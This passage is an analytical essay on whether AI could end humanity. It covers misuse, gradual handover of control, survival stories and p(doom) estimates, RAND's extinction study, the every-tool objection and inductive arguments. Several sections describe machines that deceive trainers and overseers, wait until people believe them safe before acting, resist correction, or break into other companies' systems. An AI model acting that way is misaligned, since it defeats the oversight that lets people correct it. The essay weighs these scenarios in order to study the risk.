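The danger described so far comes from misalignment, in which machines act against their makers' intentions. People could also use machines that follow orders to end humanity. In that case, the second premise concerns the goals of the people giving the orders.

Very few people want everyone dead, and those few have lacked the means. They would have needed many skilled helpers, any of whom might refuse, make a mistake or inform the police. Obedient machines with expert knowledge could replace those helpers. Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked research requests that could have led to biological weapons. A ruler might also use obedient machines to replace soldiers and officials, who have always been able to limit a ruler's power by refusing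 to obey. Everyone except the ruler could then lose power permanently.

Making machines more obedient reduces the first of these dangers but increases the second. A machine that always obeys its user will not seize power on its own initiative, but it will also obey a murderous order. A machine that refuses bad orders needs its own standard for judging them, and its makers have to get that standard right.

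In the third route, people lose control by handing decisions to machines, without any attack. A company that lets machines make its decisions outcompetes one that waits for human managers, and an army that does the same reacts faster than its enemy. Governments follow because human officials are too slow to supervise such an economy. Each step can make sense for whoever takes it. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the sequence as a transfer of authority, then a decline in people's real influence, and finally the loss of any practical way to restore it.

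People can delegate to pilots and surgeons without losing control of their lives because they can choose another surgeon, and because other people understand surgery well enough to judge the work. Delegation to machines becomes dangerous when no replacement exists and nobody can tell whether the work is good. This route leads most directly to disempowerment. It would cause extinction only if machines later used land, energy or air that people needed to live.

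### Four ways to survive

Most writers on the subject describe how humanity might be destroyed, and critics reply that the stories are speculative. Cappelen and colleagues ask instead how humanity would survive, and argue that those stories may be just as speculative. They begin with an argument that has two premises:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

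If humanity survives, at least one of these claims must be false. The paper describes two ways in which each could fail. It covers the next few thousand years, and its definition of "destruction" includes extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. The definition excludes a world in which machines govern but leave people free in their private lives.

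The first way humanity could survive is a technical plateau, in which scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming powerful enough to end humanity. Intelligence may not be a single quantity that engineers can keep increasing, and language models may run out of human writing to learn from. The counterarguments are that AI could help to improve AI, that large numbers of human-level machines could be dangerous even without superintelligence, and that performance has so far risen predictably with computing power. An obstacle that delays researchers for thirty years also matters little over thousands of years.

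The second is a cultural plateau, in which humanity bans research into more powerful systems. Such a ban would be hard to achieve because people disagree about whether the danger is real, and AI developers expect large rewards. Even if everyone agreed about the danger, each developer would gain from continuing while the whole world shared the risk, and if one stopped, its rivals would carry on.

An accident might change this, as the *Hindenburg* disaster helped to end the age of airships. But a small accident, though likely, would persuade few people, and one large enough to persuade everybody is much less likely. Some deadly technologies also never provoke a ban, such as cars, which kill more than a million people a year. The paper concludes that if a safety device stops an AI system from destroying a city, nobody may be alarmed enough to ban its successor, which could then kill everyone.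 It does not recommend letting accidents happen, but it suggests that safety researchers should plan how to turn an accident or near miss into support for a ban.

The third way humanity could survive is alignment, in which powerful machines exist but their goals give them no reason to destroy people. Indifference would be enough, and some machines might leave for space. The authors object that even indifferent machines would compete with people for resources and resist human control. They also doubt that current training methods, in which people rate a model's answers, would work on machines far more capable than the raters. They suggest that if alignment is the best hope, it may be wise to treat AI systems as partners, because machines that people try to dominate have more reason to fight back.

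The last way humanity could survive is through oversight, with people reliably detecting and disabling any machine that would destroy them. Every method of doing this relies on something that can fail, such as a tired supervisor or a faulty switch, and small risks add up. A 0.1 percent chance of disaster each year comes to about 1 percent over a decade, but 63 percent over a thousand years and 95 percent over three thousand. Safety methods will also fall behind at times, when machines acquire abilities that nobody has prepared for. Successful oversight also encourages developers to build more powerful machines, which may not be safe.

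This last objection gets much of its force from the long period used in the paper. It also assumes that the yearly risk does not shrink towards zero. If the risk started at 1 percent and halved every year, the total would stay below 2 percent forever. AI systems that helped with safety might cause such a decline, though the paper predicts that new dangers will keep interrupting it.

One paper estimates the probability of destruction, often called p(doom), by multiplying the chances that each way of surviving fails. Each chance assumes that the ways before it have failed. The paper gives several sets of numbers, including those of a strong optimist, who thinks each way has a 90 percent chance of working, and a pessimist, who thinks each has a 10 percent chance.

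| What fails | Optimist: chance of failure | Optimist: chance that all so far fail | Pessimist: chance of failure | Pessimist: chance that all so far fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Ban on research | 10% | 1% | 90% | 81% |
| Alignment | 10% | 0.1% | 90% | 72.9% |
| Oversight | 10% | 0.01% | 90% | 65.6% |

The optimist puts the chance of destruction at one in ten thousand, and the pessimist puts it at about two in three, which is 6,561 times as high. The paper mistakenly applies that ratio to the chance of survival. The optimist puts the chance of survival at 99.99 percent and the pessimist puts it at 34 percent, so the optimist's figure is only about three times as high.

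Someone who gives each way an even chance gets a 6.25 percent probability of destruction. Cappelen and colleagues think that the strong optimist is too confident and that the probability is at least 5 percent. They point out that even someone 80 percent sure of a plateau must believe that alignment or oversight would work at least 75 percent of the time to keep the probability of destruction below 5 percent.

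Estimating each chance in these calculations separately and then multiplying them gives an answer that is too low. The optimist's 90 percent for oversight has to apply in a world where powerful machines exist and alignment has already failed. If alignment failed because the machines learned to deceive their trainers, they would probably be good at deceiving their overseers too.

The answer also depends on how one divides up the problem. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses four different probabilities: that transformative AI arrives (p₁), that it takes over (p₂), that it is misaligned (p₃), and that it resists correction even though it is aligned (p₄). The formula is

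p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

With every probability at one half, this gives 18.75 percent, three times the result from *AI Survival Stories*. Here humanity survives a takeover only if the machines are both well aligned and willing to accept correction, whereas in Cappelen and colleagues' model any one of four safeguards is enough. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used different premises and reached about 5 percent by 2070 in one version, counting only machines that seek power for themselves. He warned against putting much weight on his numbers, because they were unstable. Multiplying probabilities in this way shows what follows from people's opinions without testing whether those opinions are right.

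### Why extinction is harder than catastrophe

Killing everyone is much harder than killing a very large number of people. People live in deserts, on remote islands and in the Arctic. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would have to kill almost everyone and leave the survivors unable to feed themselves or have children. People's ability to learn about the threat and respond would also have to be inadequate. A disaster that killed 99.99 percent of 8 billion people would leave 800,000. To leave fewer than 5,000, it would have to kill more than 99.9999 percent.

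In 2025 RAND, a research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and his colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They asked whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction. They considered nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the climate.

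The team judged nuclear war the least likely way to kill everyone. The world has more than 12,000 warheads, but the team concluded that some people would probably survive even if AI launched all of them. There are too few warheads to poison all the farmland, and the fires would put less ash into the air than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

Engineered diseases worried the team more. They could not show that such diseases were likely to cause extinction, but they could not rule it out. The main obstacle to extinction is that isolated communities would cut themselves off, so something would have to reach them afterwards. By then the machines might be unable to keep running. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's judgement that once enough people had died, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

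The team thought people could survive ordinary climate change, even if AI made it worse, by moving towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and releasing enough of them could leave nowhere habitable. The team called this a true extinction threat that might refute the hypothesis, though it was unclear what AI would contribute.

In all three scenarios, an AI system would need four things to succeed:

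- the objective of causing extinction
- control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and to avoid detection
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

The team concluded that an AI system lacking any one of these would fail, and that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. Vermeer still thinks someone could plausibly build a system with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

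The study makes a quick extinction in today's world look very difficult. It is less informative about a world that machines already control, the scenario Existential Risk Observatory has in mind in its reply. Past genocides did not require advanced technology, because the killers already ruled their victims. A machine that ruled the world could also take its time and would not need to hide. The difficult step would then be gaining control, and the obstacles RAND identifies matter mainly before that point.

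The requirement that AI aim at extinction also becomes weaker. People have unintentionally wiped out many species by clearing their habitats. Machines that controlled the world's industry could do the same to people if they covered farmland with power stations or changed the atmosphere to suit their factories. RAND's three scenarios do not include this possibility.

The report notes that methods could work in combination, since a disease need not be as deadly if other weapons kill the survivors. A catastrophe that left some people alive could still lead to extinction later, because a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next disaster, though it might recover first.

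### What people would do in the meantime

Detailed extinction scenarios often give people very little to do. In the worse ending of "AI 2027", a superintelligence spends about three months covering the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, then decides that people are in the way and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons. Pinker (2026) opens his sceptical essay *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* with this passage.

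Other sceptics made related complaints in 2026. Vermeer called such predictions "prophecies" rather than forecasts because each relies on untestable assumptions about how events will unfold, the Los Angeles Times reports. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* cites Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, as saying that most AI insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields their scenarios come from. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic over safety, admitted that specific scenarios were very difficult to convey, Gulf News reports.

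Coxon's difficulty is not a strong objection by itself, since Deep Blue's spectators could not foresee its moves either. The objection about human responses is more serious. Governments close borders during epidemics, and banks cut off customers they suspect of fraud. If a plan took months, thousands of people would have chances to notice something wrong, and many of them would have capable machines of their own to help.

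Writers of these scenarios usually answer that the machine would wait. In "AI 2027", it does not act until people believe the alignment problem has been solved, so they see no reason to resist. A sufficiently able machine might well do this. But as Vermeer complains, this answer makes the theory hard to test, because a machine that behaves well could then be either safe or dangerous.

If machines' abilities rise slowly, early, less able machines will probably try to deceive people and get caught, which would warn society and give it time to act. A fast intelligence explosion might skip that stage. Even without a sudden leap in ability, people could gradually become dependent on machines as managers, generals and voters actively make reasonable decisions to rely on them a little more.

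## The objection that the same reasoning would condemn every tool

According to the every-tool objection, anyone who accepts the case against a singularity should also condemn fire, knives and cars, because the same kind of reasoning applies to them. Fires destroy towns, and knives and cars kill people, but hardly anyone concludes that humanity should have done without them.

The objection is a reductio ad absurdum, which refutes a piece of reasoning by deriving something plainly false from it:

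1. Suppose this reasoning is sound: if a technology gives people great new power that nobody can fully foresee or control, it threatens to end humanity, so people should refuse it.
2. Fire, knives and motor cars all gave people great new power that nobody could fully foresee or control.
3. So each of them threatened to end humanity, and people should have refused it.
4. That is plainly false.
5. So the reasoning is not sound.

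The objection works if the reasoning against AI applies equally to a knife, however different the two are. A defender cannot answer it just by saying that AI would be more powerful than any earlier tool, because people could have said the same of many inventions when they were new. The defender has to name a difference that matters for human survival and give evidence that it exists. Refuting the argument would not show that a singularity was safe, though, because a bad argument can still have a true conclusion.

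Writers give several arguments that a singularity would be dangerous. One can test whether each argument would also condemn ordinary tools by replacing "a singularity" with "fire", "knives" or "motor cars" and changing nothing else. If the premises are still true and the conclusion is plainly false, the argument proves too much. If a premise becomes false, the objection fails against that argument, though the premise may also be false of a singularity.

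### "It gives power, and power can do harm"

The objection defeats the simplest argument, which is that a singularity could end humanity because it would create enormous power, and power can do harm. Fire, knives and cars also create power that can do harm, so the same reasoning would condemn them. The argument fails because there is no reason given why the harm would be great enough to end humanity.

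Michael Dertouzos, who headed MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, argued that more powerful tools need not make the world more dangerous. He made the case in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, an exchange of letters with Kurzweil about where technology was heading. He compared technology to an axe, which can build a house or cut off an enemy's head. He thought good and evil were in people, not in the axe, so he expected the ratio of good to evil uses to match the ratio of good to evil people, which he believed stayed fairly constant through the ages.

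That ratio can stay constant while the danger grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in 100 million wants to kill everyone. In a world of 8 billion, that is 80 people. With axes, they might kill a few hundred others before somebody stopped them. If each of them could make a disease capable of killing everyone, a single success would be enough, however well everyone else used the same knowledge. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) gives the real example of Aum Shinrikyo, a doomsday cult that tried to develop or acquire weapons to kill nearly all humans.

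Nielsen, a scientist who has worked on AI, uses "recipe for ruin" to mean a simple, cheap procedure that an ordinary person or small group could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. He holds that neither fire nor nuclear bombs are recipes for ruin, and that nobody knows of one today. He expects people to discover one eventually, and sooner with superintelligence. His argument depends on a few people being able to do catastrophic damage, not just on power being able to do harm, so it does not apply to fire.

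### "Any chance of extinction is unacceptable"

A second argument is that a singularity might end humanity, and people should never accept any chance of that. This argument also fails the test, because it would condemn fire. Fire led through metalworking and engines to nuclear weapons, and nobody can show that its chance of ending humanity was exactly zero.

The argument is an extreme form of the precautionary principle, the family of rules that allow or require restricting an activity before anyone has proved it harmful. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) accepts weak versions, such as the Rio Declaration of 1992, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Strong versions may require the people who want to do something to prove that it is safe. One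 European conference on the seas declared that if the worst case is serious enough, even a small doubt about safety is sufficient to stop an activity.

Sunstein argues that strong versions of the precautionary principle give no guidance at all, whereas the usual complaint is that they cost too much. In his view, they forbid inaction as well as action, because both can risk serious harm. Strict testing of new medicines protects patients from dangerous drugs, but patients may die while they wait for good ones. A ban on nuclear power avoids accidents but probably leads a country to burn more coal. When the US Environmental Protection Agency tried to ban asbestos, some of the likely substitutes were known to cause cancer.

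Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some risks. They mind a loss more than missing an equal gain, so they notice a patient harmed by a new drug more than one who dies without it. Many also assume that nature is benign and that danger comes mostly from human interference.

His argument applies directly to extinction. A world that had refused fire could not deflect an asteroid, and a world that refuses advanced AI might lack a defence against some future disease. Each refusal carries some chance of extinction, so a rule against taking any such chance forbids the refusal as well. A defender could instead say that people should choose the course with the lower chance of extinction. That is a better rule, but applying it requires estimating both chances, which the original argument seemed to make unnecessary.

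Sunstein writes that a one in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves extremely serious attention, although it amounts to one death on average. The difficulty is taking such unlikely disasters seriously without having to act on every imaginable one.

EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* describes a thought experiment that shows how badly this reasoning can go wrong. A mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless someone hands over five dollars. The mugger is almost certainly lying, but if the number is large enough, multiplying it by even a tiny probability that the threat is real gives an expected loss far greater than five dollars.

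Yudkowsky, who invented the case, explained in *Pascal's Mugging* why making the threat less believable does not solve the problem. A few symbols can describe an enormous number. In a notation that uses arrows for repeated powers, 3↑↑3 is 7,625,597,484,987. Adding one more arrow gives 3↑↑↑3, a tower of threes with that many levels. A threat that uses the larger number is only slightly more complicated, so there may be little reason to think it much less likely, but it involves vastly more victims.

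In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turned the threat into an offer. The mugger promises the philosopher Blaise Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days of life in return for his wallet. The mugger calculates that the deal is worth nearly 100 happy days to Pascal on average, which implies only about a one in ten quadrillion chance that the mugger will deliver, but most people would still keep the wallet.

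Critics sometimes call any argument from a small chance of a huge loss a Pascal's mugging. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* objects to this loose use of the term. The paradox concerns probabilities that seem too small to care about, and even a principled rule for ignoring them has a somewhat arbitrary cut-off. A 5 percent chance of catastrophe, the minimum that Cappelen and colleagues suggest for AI, is 500 trillion times as large as the one-in-ten-quadrillion chance in the mugging example. Someone may think 5 percent is far too high, but that is a dispute about evidence, which the paradox cannot settle.

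### A mechanism, a real chance and no recovery

A better argument makes three claims about a singularity:

1. There is a mechanism by which it could kill everyone or permanently take away people's control: machines that outplan people and resist correction.
2. On present evidence, the chance that this would happen is not negligible.
3. People could not recover afterwards.

The argument's conclusion is that a singularity carries a chance of existential catastrophe that people should take seriously. If we replace the singularity with an ordinary tool, at least one of the argument's premises becomes false.

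| Technology | Possible mechanism | What limits it | Can people recover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | It spreads by itself | Water, bare ground and lack of fuel | Yes, survivors rebuild |
| Knives | People kill one another | A killer reaches few people, and others fight back | Yes, the population grows back |
| Motor cars | Crashes, and exhaust that warms the climate | Crashes kill about one person in 7,000 each year, and people can change engines and fuels | Yes, though the climate recovers slowly |
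| Machines that outplan people | They resist correction and take control | Alignment, oversight or limits on ability, if these work | No, if everyone dies or the machines keep control |

Fire is the most interesting of these tools because it spreads without anyone's help, but it cannot learn to cross a river and goes out when its fuel runs out. Cars do their widest damage by contributing to climate change, which RAND's researchers thought humanity could survive.

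A critic could reply that this is easy to see only in hindsight. The first people who made fire might have feared that it would burn the whole world, and they had no science to reassure them. But they had seen wildfires go out. They could also light a small fire, put it out, and learn its limits from mistakes that people survived. People can test AI on a small scale too, but a test of a weak machine may reveal little about a stronger one, especially if the stronger machine can tell that it is being tested.

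People can also fail to see a real mechanism. Nielsen gives the example of Admiral William Leahy, a senior American commander who had taught physics and chemistry, and who said that the atomic bomb would never go off, "and I speak as an expert in explosives." To someone who knew only ordinary explosives, it seemed impossible to destroy a city by bringing together two pieces of metal, each light enough for one person to carry. A technology that fails the test today may therefore still be dangerous for reasons that nobody yet understands.

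When the physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb, they could explain which materials would split and how the process would run away. Nielsen thinks nobody can describe a mechanism in this much detail for superintelligence, because finding a route to catastrophe that people can describe in detail would not take superhuman intelligence. This is a fair reason to accept a general mechanism, but if a defender answers every obstacle by saying that a clever enough machine would get round it, no evidence could count against the claim. The first two premises are more convincing when they rest on things people can check, such as whether machines deceive their testers or resist being switched off.

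The premise about probability is also hard to assess. Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, for cases where people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that the uncertainty about frontier AI is worse, because nobody can list all the relevant events, and probabilities then lose much of their meaning. That is a good reason to distrust a figure such as 7 percent, but it gives no more support to a figure of zero. Someone who calls the chance negligible also needs evidence, and the record of earlier technologies is the obvious place to look.

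### Corporations as a counterexample

Corporations are a harder case than knives because they resemble the machines in the argument much more closely. A large company can do things no individual could, and it pursues profit, which is not the same as human welfare. Grace reruns the standard argument for AI risk with corporations in place of machines. Corporations pursue goals, because goal-directed behaviour is profitable. Their goals differ from those of people in general, and nobody knows how to give a company exactly the right ones. They have far more resources than any individual and use them to gain more. It would follow that corporations will take control of the future and ruin it.

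Grace accepts that this points to real problems with corporations. But people do not generally regard those problems as a threat to human survival, so the argument seems to prove too much. She anticipates three replies: corporations consist of humans, who can restrain them to some degree; they are not clever enough; and they do not pursue one set of goals consistently enough. If any of these explains why corporations are safe, she writes, anyone making the argument about AI has to mention it and show that machines are different.

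The most important difference is probably that a company depends on human staff. If it decided to poison the world, its staff might refuse to help, as any human plotter's helpers might, and they and their families would be among the victims. The company would also lose all its customers. A system of machines that could maintain itself would need neither staff nor customers.

The reply about cleverness works only if machines would be so far ahead that people's other advantages no longer protected them. A company can divide a large task among thousands of people, but some of them still have to understand its plans, and it cannot copy its best engineer. A superintelligence would not have these limits. But Grace doubts that intelligence brings power as reliably as the reply assumes. Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world, and money, allies and a good reputation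 also matter.

*Governments pose larger risks than corporations* argues that Grace chose the wrong organisations. The governments of the United States and China are much more powerful than any company, and the most powerful organisations should pose the greatest danger, just as the most powerful AI systems should. A reductio works only if its conclusion is plainly false, and it is not plainly false that governments could cause an existential catastrophe. They control the world's nuclear weapons, and some have murdered millions of their own subjects. So if the argument about AI also implies that governments are dangerous, it may be correct about both.

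Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, reply more generally that other work has already filled the gaps Grace identifies, or that a slightly different version of the argument avoids them. To answer the objection about corporations, that version would include the premise that the machines do not depend on people. This is a substantial addition, since today's AI systems do depend on people.

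Grace's example therefore still refutes any argument that relies only on superior ability and conflicting goals. People have lived for centuries with organisations that had both, and have mostly kept them under some control. But the example becomes less reassuring as companies replace their staff with machines. A company run entirely by AI would still have a corporation's goals, but no employees who could refuse an order. Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, though she does not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

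### Whether people can judge a technology at all

A more radical objection to warnings about future technology is that people are too bad at predicting the effects of technologies to decide which technologies to give up. Dertouzos argued this in *Not By Reason Alone* (2000), a column in MIT Technology Review. He was answering Bill Joy, a computer scientist at Sun Microsystems, who had called that year for people to give up certain kinds of research, including some in robotics and nanotechnology.

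Dertouzos gave examples from his own field. In 1963, engineers built computers that many people could use at once in order to share the cost of a $2 million processor. In 1970, the US military's research agency developed the Arpanet, an ancestor of the internet, so that its contractors could share machines and it would not have to buy more. Both projects mattered instead because they let people share information. He added that even hindsight does not help much, since after decades of experience people still cannot say whether cars are on balance good or bad for society.

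If we cannot tell whether cars have been good on balance, that ignorance also weakens the every-tool objection, because it undermines confidence in progress as much as it undermines alarm. The objection works only if it is plainly false that people should have refused the car, and we could not be sure of that.

Dertouzos also conflates the question of whether a technology is good on balance with the much easier question of whether it could kill everyone. Judging whether the car was good on balance means weighing deaths, pollution and ruined city centres against jobs, ambulances and freedom to travel, but most of that doesn't matter when judging whether the car could kill everyone. Kurzweil made a similar point in his letter, calling the difficulty of foreseeing every effect irrelevant. If every college biotechnology laboratory could create self-replicating pathogens, he argued, people could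 see the danger without foreseeing all the technology's uses.

Dertouzos wanted people to wait until more than imagination supported the fear, while remaining "ready to stop, when danger is imminent". In 2000 he saw no technology on the horizon that would make computers intelligent in the ordinary sense. Machines now carry out much of the research at AI companies, which is more than imagination, though it is better evidence of ability than of any tendency to take control. His policy also depends on people recognising imminent danger and still being able to stop, as they can in a car with good brakes. It would fail if a machine hid its plans, or if a feedback loop ran faster than people could react.

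### Danger without prohibition

Someone can accept that technology is dangerous and still refuse to give it up. Von Neumann (1955) took this position in *Can we survive technology?*, an essay for *Fortune*. He wrote that technology is always constructive and beneficial, directly or indirectly, but he also thought it was making the world less stable.

Von Neumann's explanation began with the size of the Earth. Faster transport and communication had mainly led people to do things over larger areas, rather than to do the same things in less time, because human reactions and habits limited how fast they could act. States and markets grew, and this expansion absorbed much of the strain as long as there was room for it. By the 1950s, weapons and industry could affect the whole planet, so there was no room left to expand.

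Von Neumann concluded that the danger of technology "is intrinsic" rather than confined to a few bad inventions. The knowledge that would let people improve the climate, for instance, would also let them use the climate as a weapon. Useful and harmful techniques lie so close together, he wrote, that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". He also concluded that the more useful a technique is, the more it can destabilise the world.

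He nevertheless called banning particular technologies a "pseudosolution", for three reasons. The branches of science are so entangled that in the long run only an end to all technological progress would work. A ban would also have to cover the whole world, because anyone who broke it would gain an advantage. An authority strong enough to enforce it could exist only if countries had already settled their conflicts. Third, giving up invention went against the outlook of the industrial age, which even two world wars had not changed. He would have preferred to abolish war, but doubted that people would manage it. The remaining option was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", along with patience, flexibility and intelligence.

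This advice suits dangers that let people correct their mistakes. It is much less comforting if one mistake could be final, because small chances of error add up over a long sequence of decisions, just as they do with oversight. Von Neumann took hope from humanity's record of surviving similar tests, but any species that can look back on its record must have survived so far. Nielsen, who builds on the essay, says he would probably leave the general problem to future generations if superintelligence were not coming. He thinks superintelligence would create dangers faster and might become a danger itself.

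Von Neumann's essay shows that the every-tool objection combines two conclusions, that a technology could end humanity and that it should be forbidden. The second is about what people should do, and it follows only if the risk outweighs what people would lose, a ban would reduce the risk, and no milder measure would do nearly as well. Finding a ban on AI absurd therefore doesn't show that AI is safe. People also forbid things that could never end humanity, such as drunk driving. They keep using fire, knives and cars despite the dangers, which they limit with building codes, age limits and driving licences.

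Some writers argue that the mere possibility of catastrophe justifies strong measures when nobody can estimate its probability. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein examines maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with a choice between two gambles. In the first, the player either wins $100 or gets shot, and in the second, the player either wins $50 or gets a slap on the wrist. When the odds are unknown, the second is clearly better, but partly because choosing it gives up only $50. A ban on advanced AI might mean giving up cures for major diseases, so maximin is much harder to defend there.

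Proposals for AI usually limit the rule to avoid condemning everything. Lawfare defends maximin regulation only where a technology creates a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophic harm, which excludes knives. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio focuses more narrowly on experiments with a non-trivial risk of producing uncontrolled AI at the human level or above. He writes that a perfectly coordinated humanity could simply avoid such experiments, but that real humanity consists of many countries and companies with wills of their own.

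Even where the risk is real, a ban is only one possible response. Sunstein suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence, so that weak evidence of harm might justify research, stronger evidence telling the public, and still stronger evidence regulation. On that approach, early signs that machines resist correction would justify more testing, but stopping an experiment would require much stronger evidence.

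## What past technologies and expert estimates say about the odds

People have developed thousands of technologies, and none has ended humanity. Many conclude that a singularity would not end it either. This inductive argument uses past technologies to estimate the risk from a new one, whereas the every-tool objection is a criticism of the reasoning behind the warnings. The estimate is a probability, not a certainty, so pointing out that the future might differ from the past is not enough to refute it. The argument is stronger when there are more past cases and when they more closely resemble a singularity.

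### How much an unbroken record can show

Suppose that humanity has developed 1,000 technologies and that each had the same independent probability p of causing extinction. The chance of surviving all of them is

(1 − p)^1000

Humanity would have had about a 1 in 23,000 chance of getting this far if p were 1 percent, and about a 5 percent chance if p were 0.3 percent. Statisticians usually reject any value of p that would give the actual record less than a 5 percent chance, so they would say with 95 percent confidence that p is below about 0.3 percent. For any large number n of trials without a failure, this upper limit is close to 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

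The true risk could be far below this limit of 0.3 percent, or zero. But if each of the next thousand technologies carried a risk that high, there would be a 95 percent chance that one of them would end humanity.

The calculation also assumes that every technology was equally dangerous. Humanity would have had the same 5 percent chance of survival if 999 technologies had been harmless and one had been 95 percent likely to kill everyone. So the record is evidence against a high total risk from past technologies, but it is much weaker evidence about the risk from any single technology.

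The limit also depends on which technologies one counts. A list of 1,000 includes things like spoons and spectacles, which nobody thinks could kill everyone. If one counts only technologies that can affect the whole planet, such as nuclear weapons, engineered germs, fossil fuels and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the list shrinks to four and the upper limit rises from 0.3 percent to 53 percent.

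Those four tests are also still in progress. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years without causing extinction, which rules out only a yearly extinction risk above about 3.6 percent. RAND's study of the weapons themselves gave much stronger reasons than this record to doubt that nuclear war would kill everyone.

### Why nobody could look back on extinction

No one can look back on a history that includes human extinction. Suppose technology is harmless on 500 planets with people like us, and on another 500 it had a 95 percent chance of killing everyone by now. About 525 planets would still have people, and historians on all of them could truthfully write that technology had never wiped out their population. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

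They disagree about how much it weakens the evidence. On one view, an unbroken record gives historians no reason to think their planet is the harmless kind, because they would find such a record on either kind. On another view, historians who don't know which kind of planet they live on should put the chance of danger at about 5 percent, because only 25 of the 525 surviving planets are dangerous. The philosopher John Leslie supports the second view with the example of a prisoner who survives a firing squad of fifty marksmen. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he would still be right to suspect the marksmen meant to miss.

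Leslie's example suggests that survival is some evidence of safety, but mainly for the technologies that people have already lived with. A prisoner who survives one firing squad learns little about whether a different squad would miss.

Disasters that kill many people but not everyone leave survivors who can record them. If ordinary technologies had often come close to ending humanity, history would probably contain several disasters that killed a tenth or a half of all people. The Second World War killed roughly 3 percent. This is good evidence that past technologies were far from causing extinction. It is weaker evidence about a machine that waits to act until it can win, because such a machine might cause no near misses.

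People who had permanently lost control to machines but survived could still look back on it, so the selection effect cannot explain why history contains no such case. A simpler explanation is that no earlier technology could make its own plans.

### Which past cases AI resembles

Estimating a probability from past cases requires a reference class, the group of cases that the new one belongs to. The inductive argument puts AI in the class of technologies. Critics object that this class is too mixed to predict anything, since it contains both glucose monitors, which keep people with diabetes alive, and computer viruses, which people write to cause damage. People who admire technology's record also tend to leave out chemical and nuclear weapons, which governments have restricted because they expected harm from them.

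Other reference classes give much worse odds. If AI is like the arrival of a more intelligent species, the odds look bleak, because many large animals died out after people reached their continents. But that class fits poorly too, because people design AI to be useful to them, and those animals had no such influence over people.

Defenders of the inductive argument reply that a general rule can be useful even if it has exceptions. Someone who believes lying is wrong can accept that a particular lie is justified, but will want a good reason first. Similarly, people could presume that a new technology is safe until specific evidence shows otherwise. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor apply this reasoning to the spread of AI, which they assume will follow the patterns of earlier technologies unless there is specific evidence against it.

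A presumption of this kind gives less protection than it seems to. Suppose someone is 90 percent sure that AI is like earlier technologies, with a 0.3 percent chance of ending humanity. They allow a 10 percent chance that AI is different, and in that case they put the danger at 20 percent. The overall risk is

0.9 × 0.3% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.27%

Almost nine-tenths of this risk comes from the possibility that AI is different from past technologies. Adding another million harmless technologies to the record would hardly change the total. The total depends mainly on how confident we can be that AI belongs with past technologies, and we can't settle that by counting them.

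Sceptics worry that "AI is different" is used to dismiss any evidence against the risk. If they cite past technologies, they hear that superintelligence is unlike any of them. If they point out that present models cause little harm, the reply is that those models are not yet superintelligent. No observation could then lower the estimated risk, and two people who agree on all the facts could keep estimates of 1 percent and 50 percent forever. Sceptics add that historians still disagree about what ended slavery, even with archives to consult, so predictions about an unprecedented machine deserve little trust when they rest on argument alone.

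This is a fair criticism of how some people argue, but it does not apply to claims that tests could refute, such as the claim that machines deceive their testers. Optimists who call every dangerous act by a machine an ordinary engineering fault have also made their view immune to evidence.

A related argument is that people will probably make AI safe through trial and error, as they did with earlier technologies. Early steam boilers exploded and early aeroplanes crashed, and engineers used what they learned to make later ones safer. But the technologies people use today are mostly those for which this worked, because people gave up on many of the others. Someone could argue just as well from airships that new technologies are often impossible to make safe, so AI probably is too. Neither argument shows whether AI is one of the technologies that can be made safe.

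Trial and error works if the early failures are survivable and resemble the later ones. AI developers have early failures to study. According to a column in the Financial Express, OpenAI models broke into the production systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, and Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed incidents of their own within about two months. People noticed and survived these failures, but it is less clear how much developers can learn from them about machines that are better at avoiding detection.

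### A catastrophe that physicists ruled out by calculation

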